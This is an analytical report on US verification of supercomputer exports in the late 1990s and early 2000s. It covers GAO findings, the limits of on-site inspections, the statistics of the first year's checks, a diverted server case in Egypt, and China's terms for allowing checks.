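The 2.61 percent figure cannot be the share of earlier sales that went to the wrong customer, because a buyer could appear in the comparison only if it tried to buy another computer within about 13 months and an agency objected. The objections to the four Indian sales rested on the sanctions of June 1998, a change in American policy, and not on new information about the buyers. The objections to the Israeli university and the four Chinese buyers, which were universities and telecommunications organizations, are better evidence for GAO's view. But the agencies were acting on a risk in those cases, and GAO reported no finding that any of the five had misused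 its first computer.

### The argument over the mandate

Administration officials had criticized the law before it was enacted. The Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997) reported that Reinsch, testifying on November 13, 1997, called the requirements "unrealistic both philosophically and procedurally". He said they would intrude on the President's conduct of foreign policy, waste scarce resources for visits, burden the intelligence agencies and help foreign competitors. He told the Wisconsin Project that Commerce would have to visit computers above 2,000 MTOPS "in perpetuity", and that the absurdity of this would soon be obvious.

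The Wisconsin Project replied that the workload would be tiny, since Reinsch's own figures showed companies exporting about two such computers a week to Tier 3. That figure proved far too low, as the 938 notices came in at about 16 a week. By late October 1999 the total had passed 2,500, so notices had averaged about 49 a week since March.

Both sides argued from this record at a House Armed Services Committee hearing on October 28, 1999, published as *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000). The President had announced in July that he would raise the notice threshold to 6,500 MTOPS, and Congress was partway through its 180-day review.

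Milhollin said the process had "performed brilliantly" and had saved companies from sales they would have regretted. Among his examples, Digital Equipment had tried to sell a computer for $250,000 to India's Nuclear Power Corporation, which ran reactors that produced plutonium, and another for $348,000 to the Harbin Institute of Technology, which he said made rocket casings for Chinese missiles. He thought all the blocked sales together might be worth $30 million to $50 million, while Compaq, which had since bought Digital, had annual revenue of $31 billion. By filling in a form and waiting ten days, he said, companies could learn for free that a customer was dangerous.

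Spence asked Reinsch whether the computers in the nine applications denied by then would have been exported without the law. Reinsch did not think so, because the exporters would probably have recognized the buyers and applied for licenses anyway. He was legally barred from discussing the buyers in public. Exporters did recognize many sensitive customers, and filed 146 license applications directly between January 1998 and March 1999. But Reinsch conceded that in the Russian cases companies had not applied when they should have. He also observed that the notice procedure made the government, rather than the seller, responsible for deciding whether a sale needed a license.

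The case against the law was strongest for the cheapest computers, which an army could buy in a shop. Dan Hoydysh of Unisys, speaking for a coalition of computer companies, said that Apple had begun selling a single-processor personal computer rated at about 2,700 MTOPS. Makers of such machines sold them to distributors, who sold them to other distributors, so nobody could identify the final user at the time of export. At least one American company had therefore stopped offering its fastest personal computers in Tier 3. Others reduced the performance of theirs to stay under 2,000 MTOPS.

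Stephen Bryen, a former Defense Department official who favored strict controls, agreed with industry on this point. He proposed exempting every machine with fewer than eight processors and tightening control of the rest. Hoydysh liked the idea. Milhollin wanted a study of the proposal's military consequences first, and Bryen wanted a study before anyone raised the threshold.

Witnesses also disagreed about whether the agencies could cope with the extra work. Milhollin estimated it at less than a tenth of the 10,000 to 12,000 applications Commerce handled each year. At the mid-1999 pace, it would have been between a fifth and a quarter of that total. Reinsch said the notices had been manageable at low volumes but the system would be in serious trouble by January.

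He was more critical of the visits, which he called the part that clearly did not work. Every time a bank or telephone company bought another computer, his staff had to return to an institution they already considered safe, which took investigators away from more suspicious cases. When GAO asked, Commerce could not give an example of another check it had been unable to make for this reason. It also had no analysis showing when the visits would become impossible. Its prediction that they would was still reasonable, because a fixed level of 2,000 MTOPS would soon have covered ordinary personal computers.

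### The bill to halt exports

On May 26, 1999, Representative Duncan Hunter introduced H.R. 1962, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Supercomputer Post-shipment Verification Act of 1999* (1999), to enforce the mandate by stopping sales. Its findings cited the first annual report, which the House committee had received that January. In it, Commerce listed 390 exports and had not completed checks on 286 of them, including 190 in China.

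The bill would have barred exports of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to any country where a required check was overdue, until Commerce had completed every required check there. By the annual report's count, 16 countries had at least one unvisited computer, among them Oman and Pakistan with one each. Most could have become eligible again after a few visits. China refused checks on the 105 computers it had received between the law's enactment and June 1998, so exports there would have stayed barred until Beijing allowed the checks.

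Hunter reasoned that a declared end use meant little if nobody could check it in person. At the October hearing he said that taking China's word for it "enters the realm of a total fiction". Unlike section 1213, the bill would have given China a reason to allow visits, but it would also have punished American sellers when their own government had failed to make them.

Congress never wrote the halt into law. In October 1999 it instead tied the level for mandatory visits to the level for notices, so that raising one would raise the other. A year later it cut the 180-day wait to 60 days. The notification requirement ended in 2001.

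## What an on-site visit could and could not establish

The 1997 law required a check on every computer, and the Commerce Department's guidelines listed what inspectors should look for. Teams from Commerce headquarters usually had two enforcement agents, who traveled for two to three weeks. They checked delivered computers in one or more countries, looked into some buyers before Commerce decided whether to grant a license, and explained American export rules to local companies.

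GAO listed the guidelines in its September 1999 review of the law. Inspectors had to determine:

- the computer's serial number and, if possible, whether anyone had upgraded it
- its location, with a full address and a contact person if the owner had resold or transferred it
- whether the owner was using it for the stated purpose
- who had remote access to it, and why
- whether it was in a secure area, and whether the security suited its function or seemed too strict for a commercial site
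- any sign of a military owner or operator, or of work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons

An on-site visit could usually establish whether the computer was there. It could only partly establish whether the computer's capacity had changed, and it provided very little information about what the computer computed.

### Whether the machine was there

When the exporter's report gave a serial number, an inspector could compare it with the one on the cabinet. If they matched, the exported machine was at that address on the day of the visit. A mismatch was harder to interpret, because the seller might have copied the number wrongly or replaced a faulty unit, or the buyer might have sent the original elsewhere and put another machine in its place. Commerce later classified visits that found a mismatch as inconclusive.

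A missing computer could have an innocent explanation. In India, agents looking for one found that the company had sent it to its office in another city. But an inspector usually had to get the new address from the owner. An owner hiding a diversion could falsely name a harmless customer, so somebody had to visit that customer too.

Even so, an inspector with no knowledge of computing could expose a diversion by checking whether a computer was at its declared location. In one check under the new law, Commerce found that two computers sent to a distributor had apparently gone on to a military end user, and it opened an investigation. A visit to Pangea, the declared end user of IBM's computers in Russia, would probably have exposed that sale as well.

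### Whether its capacity had changed

The serial number identifies the machine that was sold but does not show how many processors it has now. A ten-processor Sun E5000 would keep the same serial number after an eleventh processor raised its performance above the 2,000 MTOPS threshold. To detect the upgrade, an inspector would have to open the cabinet and count the processors, or ask the operator to display the system's configuration.

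Extra processors would show that somebody had upgraded the machine, but not that the upgrade was illegal, since the owner might have had permission or the upgraded machine might still be below the control level. An owner who knew when the inspectors were coming could remove the extra processors and put them back afterward. The agencies knew of no illegal upgrades, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the guidelines asked inspectors to look for upgrades only "if possible".

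Clusters of ordinary computers needed no license, as GAO reminded the Senate in May 2000, so an inspector could find the right server with the right number of processors and still miss a cluster in the next room. A rack of identical machines joined by a fast switch would suggest a cluster, but many businesses had racks like that.

### What it was computing

The other four guidelines concerned use, and each relied on indirect signs.

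To check whether a computer was being used for its stated purpose, an inspector could look at the building, talk to the staff and watch a program run. If a weather office had forecasters at work and maps coming off the printer, the computer was probably producing forecasts, but it could also have been doing other work at night. A use other than the stated one could be innocent, since a university that bought a server for one project might have moved on to another.

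An inspector could look for network connections and ask for a list of users to find out whether people were using the computer from elsewhere. But a bank with branches would have good reasons for network connections and remote users, and an owner could delete an account before the visit. Remote use also made the computer's location less informative, as with the networked Silicon Graphics computer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

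Under the guideline on security, heavy protection at an ordinary company was a possible sign of secret work, but it was a weak one. Banks also have guards, and a weapons program could put a server in an unguarded office. The sign was even weaker for licensed sales, because a security safeguard plan could require the buyer to keep the computer in a secure facility, so guards and locked doors might show only that the buyer was complying with the license.

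Signs of a military owner could be obvious. An inspector at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons center, would have recognized it as a military site. Civilian organizations with military ties were harder to judge. An inspector in a Chinese telephone exchange might see only telephone equipment, even if the company running it worked closely with the army.

Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories, who ran weapons calculations themselves, doubted that a visit could establish how a computer was being used. They told GAO for its September 1998 review that a computer's use was easy to conceal, partly because the inspectors had received no training specific to computers.

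Suppose an institute uses one computer to model both groundwater and the shock waves in a warhead. Before a visit, a scientist copies the weapons program to tape, deletes it from the computer and leaves the groundwater model running. The cabinet and processors look the same as before. The disk may still hold traces of the deleted files, and the usage records may show more hours than the groundwater work would account for. A specialist might find this evidence, but an agent trained in criminal investigation would probably not know where to look.

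### What a favorable result meant

Commerce counted a check as favorable if the inspector had seen the computer during an on-site visit and found nothing inconsistent with the license or license exception. It counted a check as unfavorable if the inspector had found that the actual end use differed from the intended one. Inspectors who asked fewer questions were less likely to notice a problem and therefore more likely to report a favorable result.

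Commerce reported that all 104 checks it completed on exports from the law's first year were favorable. That total left out the only known failure, the check that found the two computers with a military user, because Commerce had not yet completed it.

A favorable result applied only to the day of the visit. In a 2003 letter, the Commerce Department wrote that a check was "valid for the location and use of an item at one point in time". The buyer could move the computer, upgrade it or give it a new task as soon as the inspectors left.

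### Safeguard plans and the cost of better evidence

Better evidence about use had to come from inside the machine. The government could have asked for it through security safeguard plans. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a web page from BXA's successor, sets out a standard version from after a rule change in April 2006. The wording may differ from the plans of the 1990s, but the page gives a detailed picture of how such a plan worked. The buyer agreed to:

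- use the computer only for approved activities, and never for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them
- get written permission before moving the computer to a new user or raising its speed
- block remote users from creating, loading or running programs unless the bureau had approved it
- log all use and keep the logs for at least two years
- have its own security staff inspect programs as necessary and remove any that broke the license conditions
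- admit American officials at short notice to analyze the programs, read current and archived logs, and confirm that every user was acceptable

The rule on remote use did not restrict ordinary business. For example, a bank clerk in another city could enter a payment into an approved program, because that did not count as running the clerk's own program.

The logs would help with the groundwater example, since they would show who had run which program and for how long. But the institute's own staff would keep the logs, name the programs and control the passwords. If its managers were part of the deception, they could falsify the records inspectors came to read. The plan worked better against an employee who misused the computer without the managers' knowledge.

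An expert could test the records by comparing them with the programs on the disk, the backup tapes and the processor time each job had used. GAO accepted that this kind of review could verify use but called it costly and intrusive. It would also have required longer visits. Commerce wrote in 2003 that recent trips to India and Hong Kong had each covered about 40 checks. If the trips lasted the usual two to three weeks, the agents made roughly three or four checks each working day. That left perhaps two hours per site, including travel, which is too little time to examine two years of logs.

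The intrusiveness of these visits was also a serious obstacle. A telephone company or bank would have to let foreign officials search a machine full of its customers' data. A government might refuse to allow visits on short notice. In 1998 the Russian government asked GAO auditors for more notice before a visit to one computer site than their schedule allowed. In 2003 GAO found that Russia did not require notice of American checks, although government organizations there sometimes needed to clear them in advance.

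Remote monitoring would have avoided the need for inspectors to travel, because software on the machine could have reported its activity over a data link. But the buyer would have had to accept a permanent American connection to its computer.

Commerce officials told GAO in 1998 that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They said the exporter was ultimately responsible for monitoring the safeguard plans.

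Exporters had some advantages as inspectors because their engineers knew the machines and often went to the sites to repair them. But an exporter that reported its customer risked losing the maintenance contract and the next sale. The plans that Commerce attached to the 16 licenses it approved under the 1997 law therefore gave the government inspection rights that it did not normally use.

With resident monitoring, the seller or a government stations someone at the site to watch the work as it runs. This removes the gap between visits and makes it harder to hide misuse before an inspection. But the host must consent, and the monitor must be paid for the life of the machine and be skilled enough to recognize a weapons calculation labeled as something else. The Next Platform, a trade publication on high-end computing, has described ongoing monitoring as likely for any IBM system above a certain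 performance level, and used the word "spy" for it, but this is weak evidence about the 1990s.

A weather service is probably the easiest customer to supervise, with or without a resident monitor, because it runs a few known programs on a fixed schedule and an unfamiliar job would stand out. A university with hundreds of users writing new programs would be much harder to watch. Supervision had drawbacks even at a weather service, since in India it shut scientists out of their weather bureau's Cray.

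### Tags and technical safeguards

The House select committee that described the Changsha diversion also listed ways to check on exports with fewer visits. One was tagging, which it took from a 1996 RAND study. A tag is an active device, attached to the exported item, that finds its position by satellite navigation and sends an encrypted report over a wireless network. It might also report on activity, so a tag on a machine tool could reveal that the owner was making parts that resembled aircraft components. Early versions were already being used to monitor nuclear materials.

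RAND attached several conditions to tagging. The tagged item had to be physically large, such as a group of machine tools or a helicopter engine. Every seller of the technology had to take part, because buyers would otherwise choose untagged goods, and the buyers would probably have to cooperate too. An attempt by a buyer to hide an item's position would itself be evidence of a problem. RAND thought tagging could become important but should never be the only form of oversight.

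A tracking tag would have suited a supercomputer in a large cabinet better than a small server. It could have shown that a server had moved from Hong Kong to Changsha, if its signal could be received outside the building. It would not have detected an added processor board or a new program unless it was also connected to the computer's internal records.

The committee also described four technical safeguards that were in advanced development in the United States in 1994:

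- A controlled version of the Unix operating system would run only programs approved in advance. It would suit weather centers, oil companies, car makers and banks.
- A "black box" inside the computer would record its activity on storage that nobody could rewrite, much like the flight recorder in an aircraft.
- "Meltdown" software would need an update from the manufacturer at fixed times, and the computer would stop working without it.
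- Automated auditing tools would search large activity logs for the few events that deserved an expert's attention.

Several problems with safeguard plans could have been addressed with technology. A black box would have made it harder for the buyer's staff to falsify records, and auditing tools would have made those records easier to read. Meltdown software would have given the seller some power over a buyer that refused a visit.

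The owner would still have physical possession of the machine, so a weapons laboratory with good programmers might replace the operating system or disconnect the recorder. An approved program could also be used for an unapproved purpose, since a general program for fluid flow can take many different inputs. According to the committee, nobody had shown that any of the four methods met all three requirements of being inexpensive, sensitive enough to catch most illegal activity, and hard for a determined opponent to defeat. The methods were unlikely to be widely adopted, although the auditing tools looked promising.

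### GAO's review of January 2004

The broadest evidence on the visits comes from GAO's January 2004 report, GAO-04-357. It covered dual-use goods of every kind, so its figures are not specific to computers. GAO examined fiscal years 2000 to 2002 and 14 countries of concern, including China, India, Israel and Russia. Commerce had approved 7,680 licenses for those countries and completed checks on 428, about 6 percent. GAO read the reports on all 428, surveyed the agents, interviewed 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, and watched an inspection in Russia.

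Inspectors rated 82 percent of the 428 checks favorable, or about 350. In 62 of those, more than one in six, no agent had seen the item. Inspectors made 104 of the checks at the importer's office instead of the end user's, and rated 57 of them favorable. These 57 probably overlap with the 62.

Some of the unseen items were portable, and others were consumable or had been built into another product. In January 2003 agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras for sales demonstrations. All but one were elsewhere in the country, and the agents rated the check favorable after talking to company officials. A large server is easier to inspect because it usually stays in one room, so the share of unseen items may have been lower for computers.

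Nearly all the licenses carried conditions, but inspectors often did not check them. Nine of the 25 companies told GAO that American officials had not asked about the conditions or tried to verify compliance. Only five had a copy of the conditions, and another 13 said they knew about them but had nothing in writing. When GAO asked one Indian company for its license conditions, the company produced the sales contract. Commerce required exporters to pass the conditions on but did not say they had to do so in writing.

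GAO surveyed 35 agents who had made on-site visits, and 26 replied. About two-thirds found it very or generally easy to assess compliance with license conditions on digital computers, general electrical equipment and machine tools, but about three-quarters did not find it easy for information systems, including software. The first result seems to contradict the Energy Department's scientists. The two results are consistent if the agents were thinking mainly of physical conditions, such as where a computer was and who could enter the room. Over three-quarters of the agents had received no training in electronics, telecommunications or information security, and 22 of the 26 said more technical training would help.

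Specialists could establish more during a visit. Before a visit to China in February 2003, engineers from Commerce and the Defense Department spent a day studying the semiconductor manufacturing tools they would inspect and how to judge compliance. After examining the equipment, they concluded that the company had followed its license conditions. In October 2003 Commerce introduced a one-day technical course for inspection teams, and two agents had taken it by December.

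GAO concluded that the visits gave only limited assurance that buyers were using sensitive goods properly. It recommended better technical training, checks on license conditions during every visit, and written notice of the conditions to end users. Commerce generally agreed with the recommendations but thought GAO expected too much of a visit. It believed a visit could verify delivery to the stated user for the stated purpose, and that the findings were also useful when the buyer next wanted American goods. GAO replied that Commerce, in its own guidance, called the visits the first line of defense against illegal transfers after export. GAO changed "little assurance" in the draft title to "limited assurance" in the published one but kept its conclusions.

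Commerce accepted that the favorable ratings GAO had singled out were wrong. It said that under a procedure in force since June 2003, inspectors would have recorded those checks as limited, unfavorable or inconclusive. The procedure also required inspectors to bring a copy of the license conditions.

An unfavorable check had modest consequences. Agents making checks abroad had no authority to investigate. After 81 unfavorable checks worldwide, Commerce had placed 53 companies on an internal Watch List that exporters could not see, and listed companies could still receive licenses. A senior official described an unfavorable check as the opinion of two individuals, and Commerce said no closed enforcement case had begun with such a check. It did cite a license application it had recently refused because a visit showed the buyer was illegally diverting crime-control equipment to China.

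## The first year of mandatory checks, counted

In the first year of the 1997 law, from November 18, 1997 to November 17, 1998, American companies exported 390 high-performance computers to Tier 3 countries. The Commerce Department completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 percent. It checked one of the 191 computers sent to China and about half of those sent to other Tier 3 countries.

Officials had expected fewer exports. According to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Report* (1999), a press release about the first annual report to Congress, companies had sold only 279 such computers to Tier 3 in the previous calendar year. The department withheld the report itself because it contained sensitive business information, but GAO later published the counts by country.

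### Where the inspectors went

The two-agent teams from Washington made five trips of two to three weeks each in fiscal year 1998, which ended that September. Two trips were to Russia, one each to Israel, Egypt and India, and none to China.

Those four countries account for 85 of the 104 completed checks. The other 19, including 11 in the United Arab Emirates and one in China, were in countries that no team is known to have visited that fiscal year. Embassy staff probably did most of these, although a team could have done some in the last seven weeks of the law's first year.

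| Country | Exported | Checked | Share checked | Visit requested or planned | Not checked for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% | 3 | 187 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% | 36 | 4 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% | 11 | 1 |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% | 9 | 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% | 7 | 2 |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% | 7 | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | 2 | 25% | 6 | 0 |
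| 12 others | 16 | 5 | 31% | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% | 90 | 196 |

The 187 computers in China could not be checked because Beijing allowed no visits before June 1998 and afterward allowed them only under conditions that these sales did not meet. Outside China, 96 computers had no completed check, and 87 of those were waiting for an embassy to act or for a team to arrive.

Of the remaining nine, two were canceled orders, two were under investigation, and five had ended up in countries where the law required no check or on ships controlled by companies from such countries. Without the canceled orders and those five, the share checked is still 27 percent.

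### What this coverage could detect

Suppose that buyers had diverted five of the 199 computers outside China and that inspectors had chosen their 103 visits at random. The visits would have missed all five only if every one of them was among the 96 unvisited machines. The chance that the first was unvisited is 96 in 199. If it was, 95 unvisited machines remain among 198, and so on:

(96/199) × (95/198) × (94/197) × (93/196) × (92/195) ≈ 0.025

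The inspectors would therefore have had about a 97.5 percent chance of visiting at least one diverted computer. In China, with five diverted computers among 191 and a single visit, the chance was 2.6 percent.

Outside China, the chance that inspectors visited at least one diverted computer depends heavily on how many there were. It falls to 77 percent if two were diverted and to 52 percent if only one was. If five were diverted, inspectors would on average have visited between two and three, and the chance of reaching all five was only 3.5 percent. Visits on this scale could probably have revealed a pattern of diversion, but they could not have accounted for every machine, which was the purpose of the law.

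The same arithmetic partly supports William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary, who wanted to choose which computers to visit. If five of the 191 computers in China had been diverted, 25 random visits would have given an even chance of reaching at least one of them, and 70 would have given a 90 percent chance. The department could therefore have had a good chance of discovering a problem without visiting all 191, provided that its own inspectors chose which ones to visit.

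In practice, all these figures are upper bounds, because they give the chance of visiting a diverted computer, and an inspector may not recognize one. If inspectors recognized half of the diverted machines they saw, the chance of detecting at least one outside China would fall from 97.5 to about 78 percent. In China it would fall to 1.3 percent.

The inspected computers were also not a random sample. A buyer that had passed its computer to an army had a reason to avoid inspectors, and a government that knew about the transfer could steer them elsewhere. In the Bureau of Export Administration's *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999), the press release on the second annual report, Reinsch complained that the destination country could "pick and choose which computers it permits us to see". Inspectors could in principle have found more diverted computers than random visits would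 by going to the most suspicious buyers first. But the law gave every computer equal priority, and Reinsch was asking for the discretion to choose which to check.

Diversions may also come in groups, since a dealer willing to mislead an American supplier about one machine might do so about several. If all five diverted computers had gone to one site, which inspectors would have either visited or missed, the chance of finding them would have been closer to the 52 percent for a single computer.

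### The two servers in Egypt

Only one check is known to have detected a diversion. It found two computers that had apparently gone from a distributor to a military end user. GAO did not name the country, the manufacturer or the buyer.

The computers were very probably the two servers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's case against Sun Microsystems. The January 2002 charging letter alleged that Sun had exported the servers, Enterprise models rated at 2,475 MTOPS, to a military end user in Egypt without a license, and that Sun's authorized distributor in Egypt had transferred them to that user. The 2003 settlement identified the buyer as the Egyptian Army.

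Both accounts involve two computers, a distributor and a military buyer in the same period. Commerce counted the two computers under investigation among the special cases, and only Israel, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had two or more of those, which narrows the possible countries to three. A team from Washington went to Egypt during fiscal year 1998. No published document states that the two cases are the same, but they match closely on every point that can be compared.

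The bureau gave two dates for the export. Its charging letter dated the export to about March 17, 1998, and the transfer to the military to March or April. The settlement changed the export date to about December 27, 1997, and the bureau's press release also gave December. The law required a check whichever date is right, but exporters had to notify the government in advance only from February 3, 1998. If it was December, no agency had a chance to object before the servers left, and the visit may have been the first time American officials looked at the buyer. None of the Egyptian charges concerned a missing notice, which fits the December date.

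GAO told Congress in October 1999 that Commerce was still investigating the case. Sun received the charges more than two years later and settled in December 2003, about five years after the first year of checks ended. It paid $22,000 for the two charges involving Egypt.

The settlement did not require the servers' return. For a year Sun needed the bureau's written consent to deal with the Egyptian Army, except to service products it had sold there in accordance with the regulations. If the bureau asked, Sun also had to help arrange new visits to the servers and make reasonable efforts to get any approvals the visits needed. Six years after the sale, American officials knew who had the servers but still could not be sure of getting access to them.

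Including these two servers, inspectors had looked into about 105 computers outside China and found that two had been diverted. At the same rate, three or four of the 190 unchecked computers in China would have been diverted. But one incident is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and Chinese buyers may have been more or less likely to divert machines than buyers elsewhere.

### The cost in agents' time

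Commerce had complained that the checks took agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible, but GAO replied that Commerce had no examples or analysis to support this.

The published figures suggest that the foreign trips used little of the agents' time. Five trips of two to three weeks, each by two agents, come to 20 to 30 agent-weeks. The Bureau of Export Administration's annual report for fiscal year 2000 lists 162 enforcement staff, 104 of them special agents. If each agent worked about 48 weeks a year, together they worked about 5,000 weeks, and the trips would have taken well under 1 percent of that time. The bureau may have had fewer agents in 1998, but with half as many, the share would still be about 1 percent.

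This estimate leaves out preparation, reports and the hours of embassy staff, who had other work. Commerce also had to match each exported computer with a buyer and arrange the visit. It gave this job to its Office of Enforcement Analysis, which had a separate division for high-performance computers.

No published account gives the cost of the computer visits in dollars. Clinton (2000), in *Six Month Periodic Review with Regards to the Lapse of the Export*, reported that Commerce spent about $24.3 million on all export controls in the six months to February 19, 2000. In the same period, agents opened 531 investigations and closed 440. Investigations continued as visits to computers increased, but without comparable figures from before the law, it is unclear whether the visits slowed them down.

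Commerce had a stronger argument about which buyers took up its time. In the first year, more than half of the computers it checked were at utilities, communications companies and financial firms. In the second year, the overwhelming majority of checks were at banks, telecommunications providers, insurance companies and railroads. Many of these buyers received more than one visit.

The Egyptian case fits this argument, since the servers had gone to a distributor, and an inspector free to choose sites might have visited that kind of buyer early. But agencies disagreed about which customers were safe. Commerce listed telephone companies among the legitimate businesses its checks were disturbing, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had objected to many sales to Chinese telecommunications organizations. If Commerce alone had chosen the sites, it might have skipped some of the buyers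 that worried the other agencies most.

### The counts after the first year

In the second year, which ended in November 1999, companies exported nearly 700 computers to Tier 3, including 473 to China. Commerce officials made over 240 visits, more than twice as many as in the first year. The Bureau of Export Administration's release on the second year gave the first year's total as 101, instead of the 104 the bureau had reported in January, and did not explain the difference.

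The visits covered about a third of the exports, a larger share than in the first year. In China, inspectors made 46 visits and reported no problems. If the 46 were a random sample of that year's 473 machines, and buyers had diverted five of the 473, inspectors had about a 40 percent chance of visiting at least one diverted machine. That is much higher than 2.6 percent, but it is an upper bound for the same reasons.

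Coverage outside China is harder to calculate. About 194 visits took place there, against roughly 227 new computers. If all the visits were to new computers, coverage was about 85 percent. But Commerce had also planned or requested visits to 87 computers left over from the first year. If the 194 visits included all of those, only about 107 were to new computers, and coverage was 47 percent, slightly below the first year's 52 percent. Commerce therefore may not have reached a larger share of new computers outside China, even though it made more visits.

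Over the two years, companies exported about 1,090 computers and Commerce checked about 345 of them. Roughly 745 had no completed check, up from 286 after the first year. Commerce doubled its visits, although it had feared that the work would soon be impossible. The backlog still grew because sales to China rose so quickly.

No later annual figures for computers alone are available. In fiscal year 2000, the bureau counted 684 post-shipment checks on all kinds of goods, 473 by its own agents and 211 by embassy staff. Commerce later reported a pace of about 40 checks per trip in India and Hong Kong. At that pace, the agents' 473 checks would take 12 trips, or 48 to 72 agent-weeks.

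Forty-five of the 684 checks, or nearly 7 percent, produced information that called for further action, such as an investigation or the revocation of a license. The first year's computer checks had found one known case of diversion in about 105 machines. The comparison is rough, because the 684 checks included computers and "further action" covered more than diversion. Still, the difference is consistent with Reinsch's complaint that visiting every computer sent agents to many buyers who had done nothing wrong.

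The number of end-use checks on all American goods in China reached 100 in September 2000. Most were on high-performance computers, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *U.S. Completes 100th End-Use Check in China* (2000). Inspectors had made 47 computer checks there by November 1999, so they made at most 53 more over the next ten months.

In 2001, Commerce agents made more than 1,000 end-use checks in 86 countries, according to FreightWaves' *Commerce Department Advises Exporters of Verified End Users*. If that figure includes checks on buyers before a license was granted, it may be only slightly higher than the comparable total of 965 for fiscal year 2000.

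In January 2002 Michael Garcia, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified that about 700 inspections were still outstanding. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that this number included computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled. It is close to the roughly 745 outstanding at the end of 1999, although by then Congress had tied the requirement to a rising speed threshold, so fewer new machines needed inspection.

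According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report for fiscal year 2002, the bureau was stationing more agents abroad. It had agents living in Beijing and Moscow, was sending others to Abu Dhabi and Cairo, and planned further posts in Singapore, New Delhi and Shanghai. A resident agent could visit a site without waiting for a team from Washington, and could return to a doubtful one.

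In June 2002 the bureau also began publishing an Unverified List of foreign companies it had been unable to check. Exporters had to inquire further before selling to a listed company. The first list had 11 names, nine of them in China.

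## China's resistance to American on-site checks

The United States began asking China to allow post-shipment checks in the early 1980s, but Beijing refused until June 1998. It then accepted visits on terms that let it decide whether and when each one took place. For more than two decades afterward, American officials complained of delays and tried various ways to get faster access.

### The objection from sovereignty

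In its 1999 review of the law, GAO gave China's reason as "sovereignty concerns". Cupitt and Murayama interviewed officials and company managers in Beijing and Shanghai in May 1998, a month before the two governments reached an arrangement. In *Export Controls in the People's Republic of China 1998* (1999), they wrote that American checks conflicted with Chinese norms on sovereignty and foreign intervention, and that distrust on security matters added to the resistance. They also cited the history of foreign powers intervening in China. They quote no official on this point and summarize it in their own words.

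China cooperated closely with two inspection bodies that worked under treaties it had joined: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, and the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, which had already made several inspections in China. American checks, however, had no basis in a treaty. Nearly all the Chinese officials and scholars whom Cupitt and Murayama consulted preferred export rules based on treaties to rules agreed among a group of supplier countries. Some officials also distrusted American judgments about which buyers were dangerous, especially when Washington offered little evidence.

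China treated its own exports similarly. It required the buyer's government to promise that sensitive goods would be used for peaceful purposes, but it did not send anyone to check. One official said that China relied on "trust" for its nuclear exports.

Beijing also accepted some less intrusive American inquiries. Embassy staff could look into a buyer before Washington decided on a license, sometimes with a site visit, if the Chinese authorities agreed. From 1985 the foreign trade ministry, later MOFTEC, issued statements naming the user and purpose of imported goods, about 1,000 in the first year and about 8,000 a year by the mid-1990s. The main dispute was therefore over foreign officials inspecting the goods after the sale.

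Private companies sometimes overcame Chinese resistance. One Japanese company reached an understanding with its Chinese joint-venture partner by presenting export control as company policy, without mentioning the Japanese government. This single case is consistent with the view that China objected mainly to a foreign state being involved.

Washington had nearly settled the matter once before, when Commerce Secretary Barbara Franklin signed a memorandum on post-shipment checks with Chinese officials. Cupitt and Murayama date it to 1991, although Franklin took office only in 1992. Talks on how to conduct the checks then reached an impasse, and the memorandum never took effect. The Cox Report observed that China had lost little by refusing, because Washington went on approving computer exports and their number grew.

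### How Britain, Germany and France handled checks

GAO learned on visits in 1998 that three American allies, Britain, Germany and France, also barred US officials from carrying out post-shipment checks. Their own authorities inspected the goods and sent Washington the results. A government could therefore have reasons other than hiding a diversion for keeping American inspectors out.

This method depends on the United States trusting the government that does the inspecting. The three European countries belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, ran their own export controls, and were in Tier 1. The United States mainly worried that computers sent there might be resold to another country.

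American officials worried that the Chinese buyer itself might belong to the state. China's trade ministry, MOFTEC, had also given them two contradictory accounts of the Changsha institute that received the Sun server. Few people in Congress would have trusted a report from the ministry alone.

### The arrangement of June 1998

President Clinton visited China in late June 1998, and the White House listed a new mechanism for checking American exports among the trip's achievements. The Commerce Department and China's trade ministry, MOFTEC, had agreed on a memorandum of understanding that applied to goods shipped from June 26. GAO noted that the memorandum was not legally binding.

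The Chinese procedure resembled the European method, except that an American could be present. According to Cupitt and Murayama, the United States first made a request, which the Chinese side treated as a "suggestion". If MOFTEC agreed, staff from its Export Control Division carried out the inspection and invited American officials to take part. Iain Baird, a senior official in the Bureau of Export Administration, likewise said that the ministry conducted the checks in the presence of the American commercial attaché.

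The Cox Report, published in May 1999, disclosed five conditions:

- China regarded American requests as non-binding.
- A Chinese ministry, and not American officials, would conduct any check.
- American embassy and consulate staff could attend only if China invited them.
- China would decide when a check took place, and whether it took place at all.
- China would allow no check on a computer that had been in the country for more than six months.

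The committee called the terms "wholly inadequate" but could not print them in full. The Clinton administration told it that China would object to publication, and barred any further description. The committee reported several conditions as things China "insists" or "argues", so without the full text, readers could not tell which conditions were in the memorandum and which were China's interpretation of it.

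Practice may have been somewhat looser than the list suggests. In its press release on the 100th check, the Commerce Department (2000) wrote that a representative of its export bureau visited the users. It did not mention Chinese inspectors, though it may only have been simplifying its description of a joint visit.

The six-month limit mattered because American law set no deadline for the checks. Commerce could visit a computer in Israel two years after export and still comply, but a computer in China that went unvisited for its first six months could be checked only if Beijing made an exception.

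### Why 190 of 191 computers went unchecked

Commerce gave Congress these reasons for the missing checks on the 191 computers sent to China in the law's first year:

| Status of the computer | Number |
|---|---|
| Shipped before the arrangement took effect | 105 |
| Shipped afterward, without a Chinese end-user certificate | 82 |
| Check requested but not yet made | 3 |
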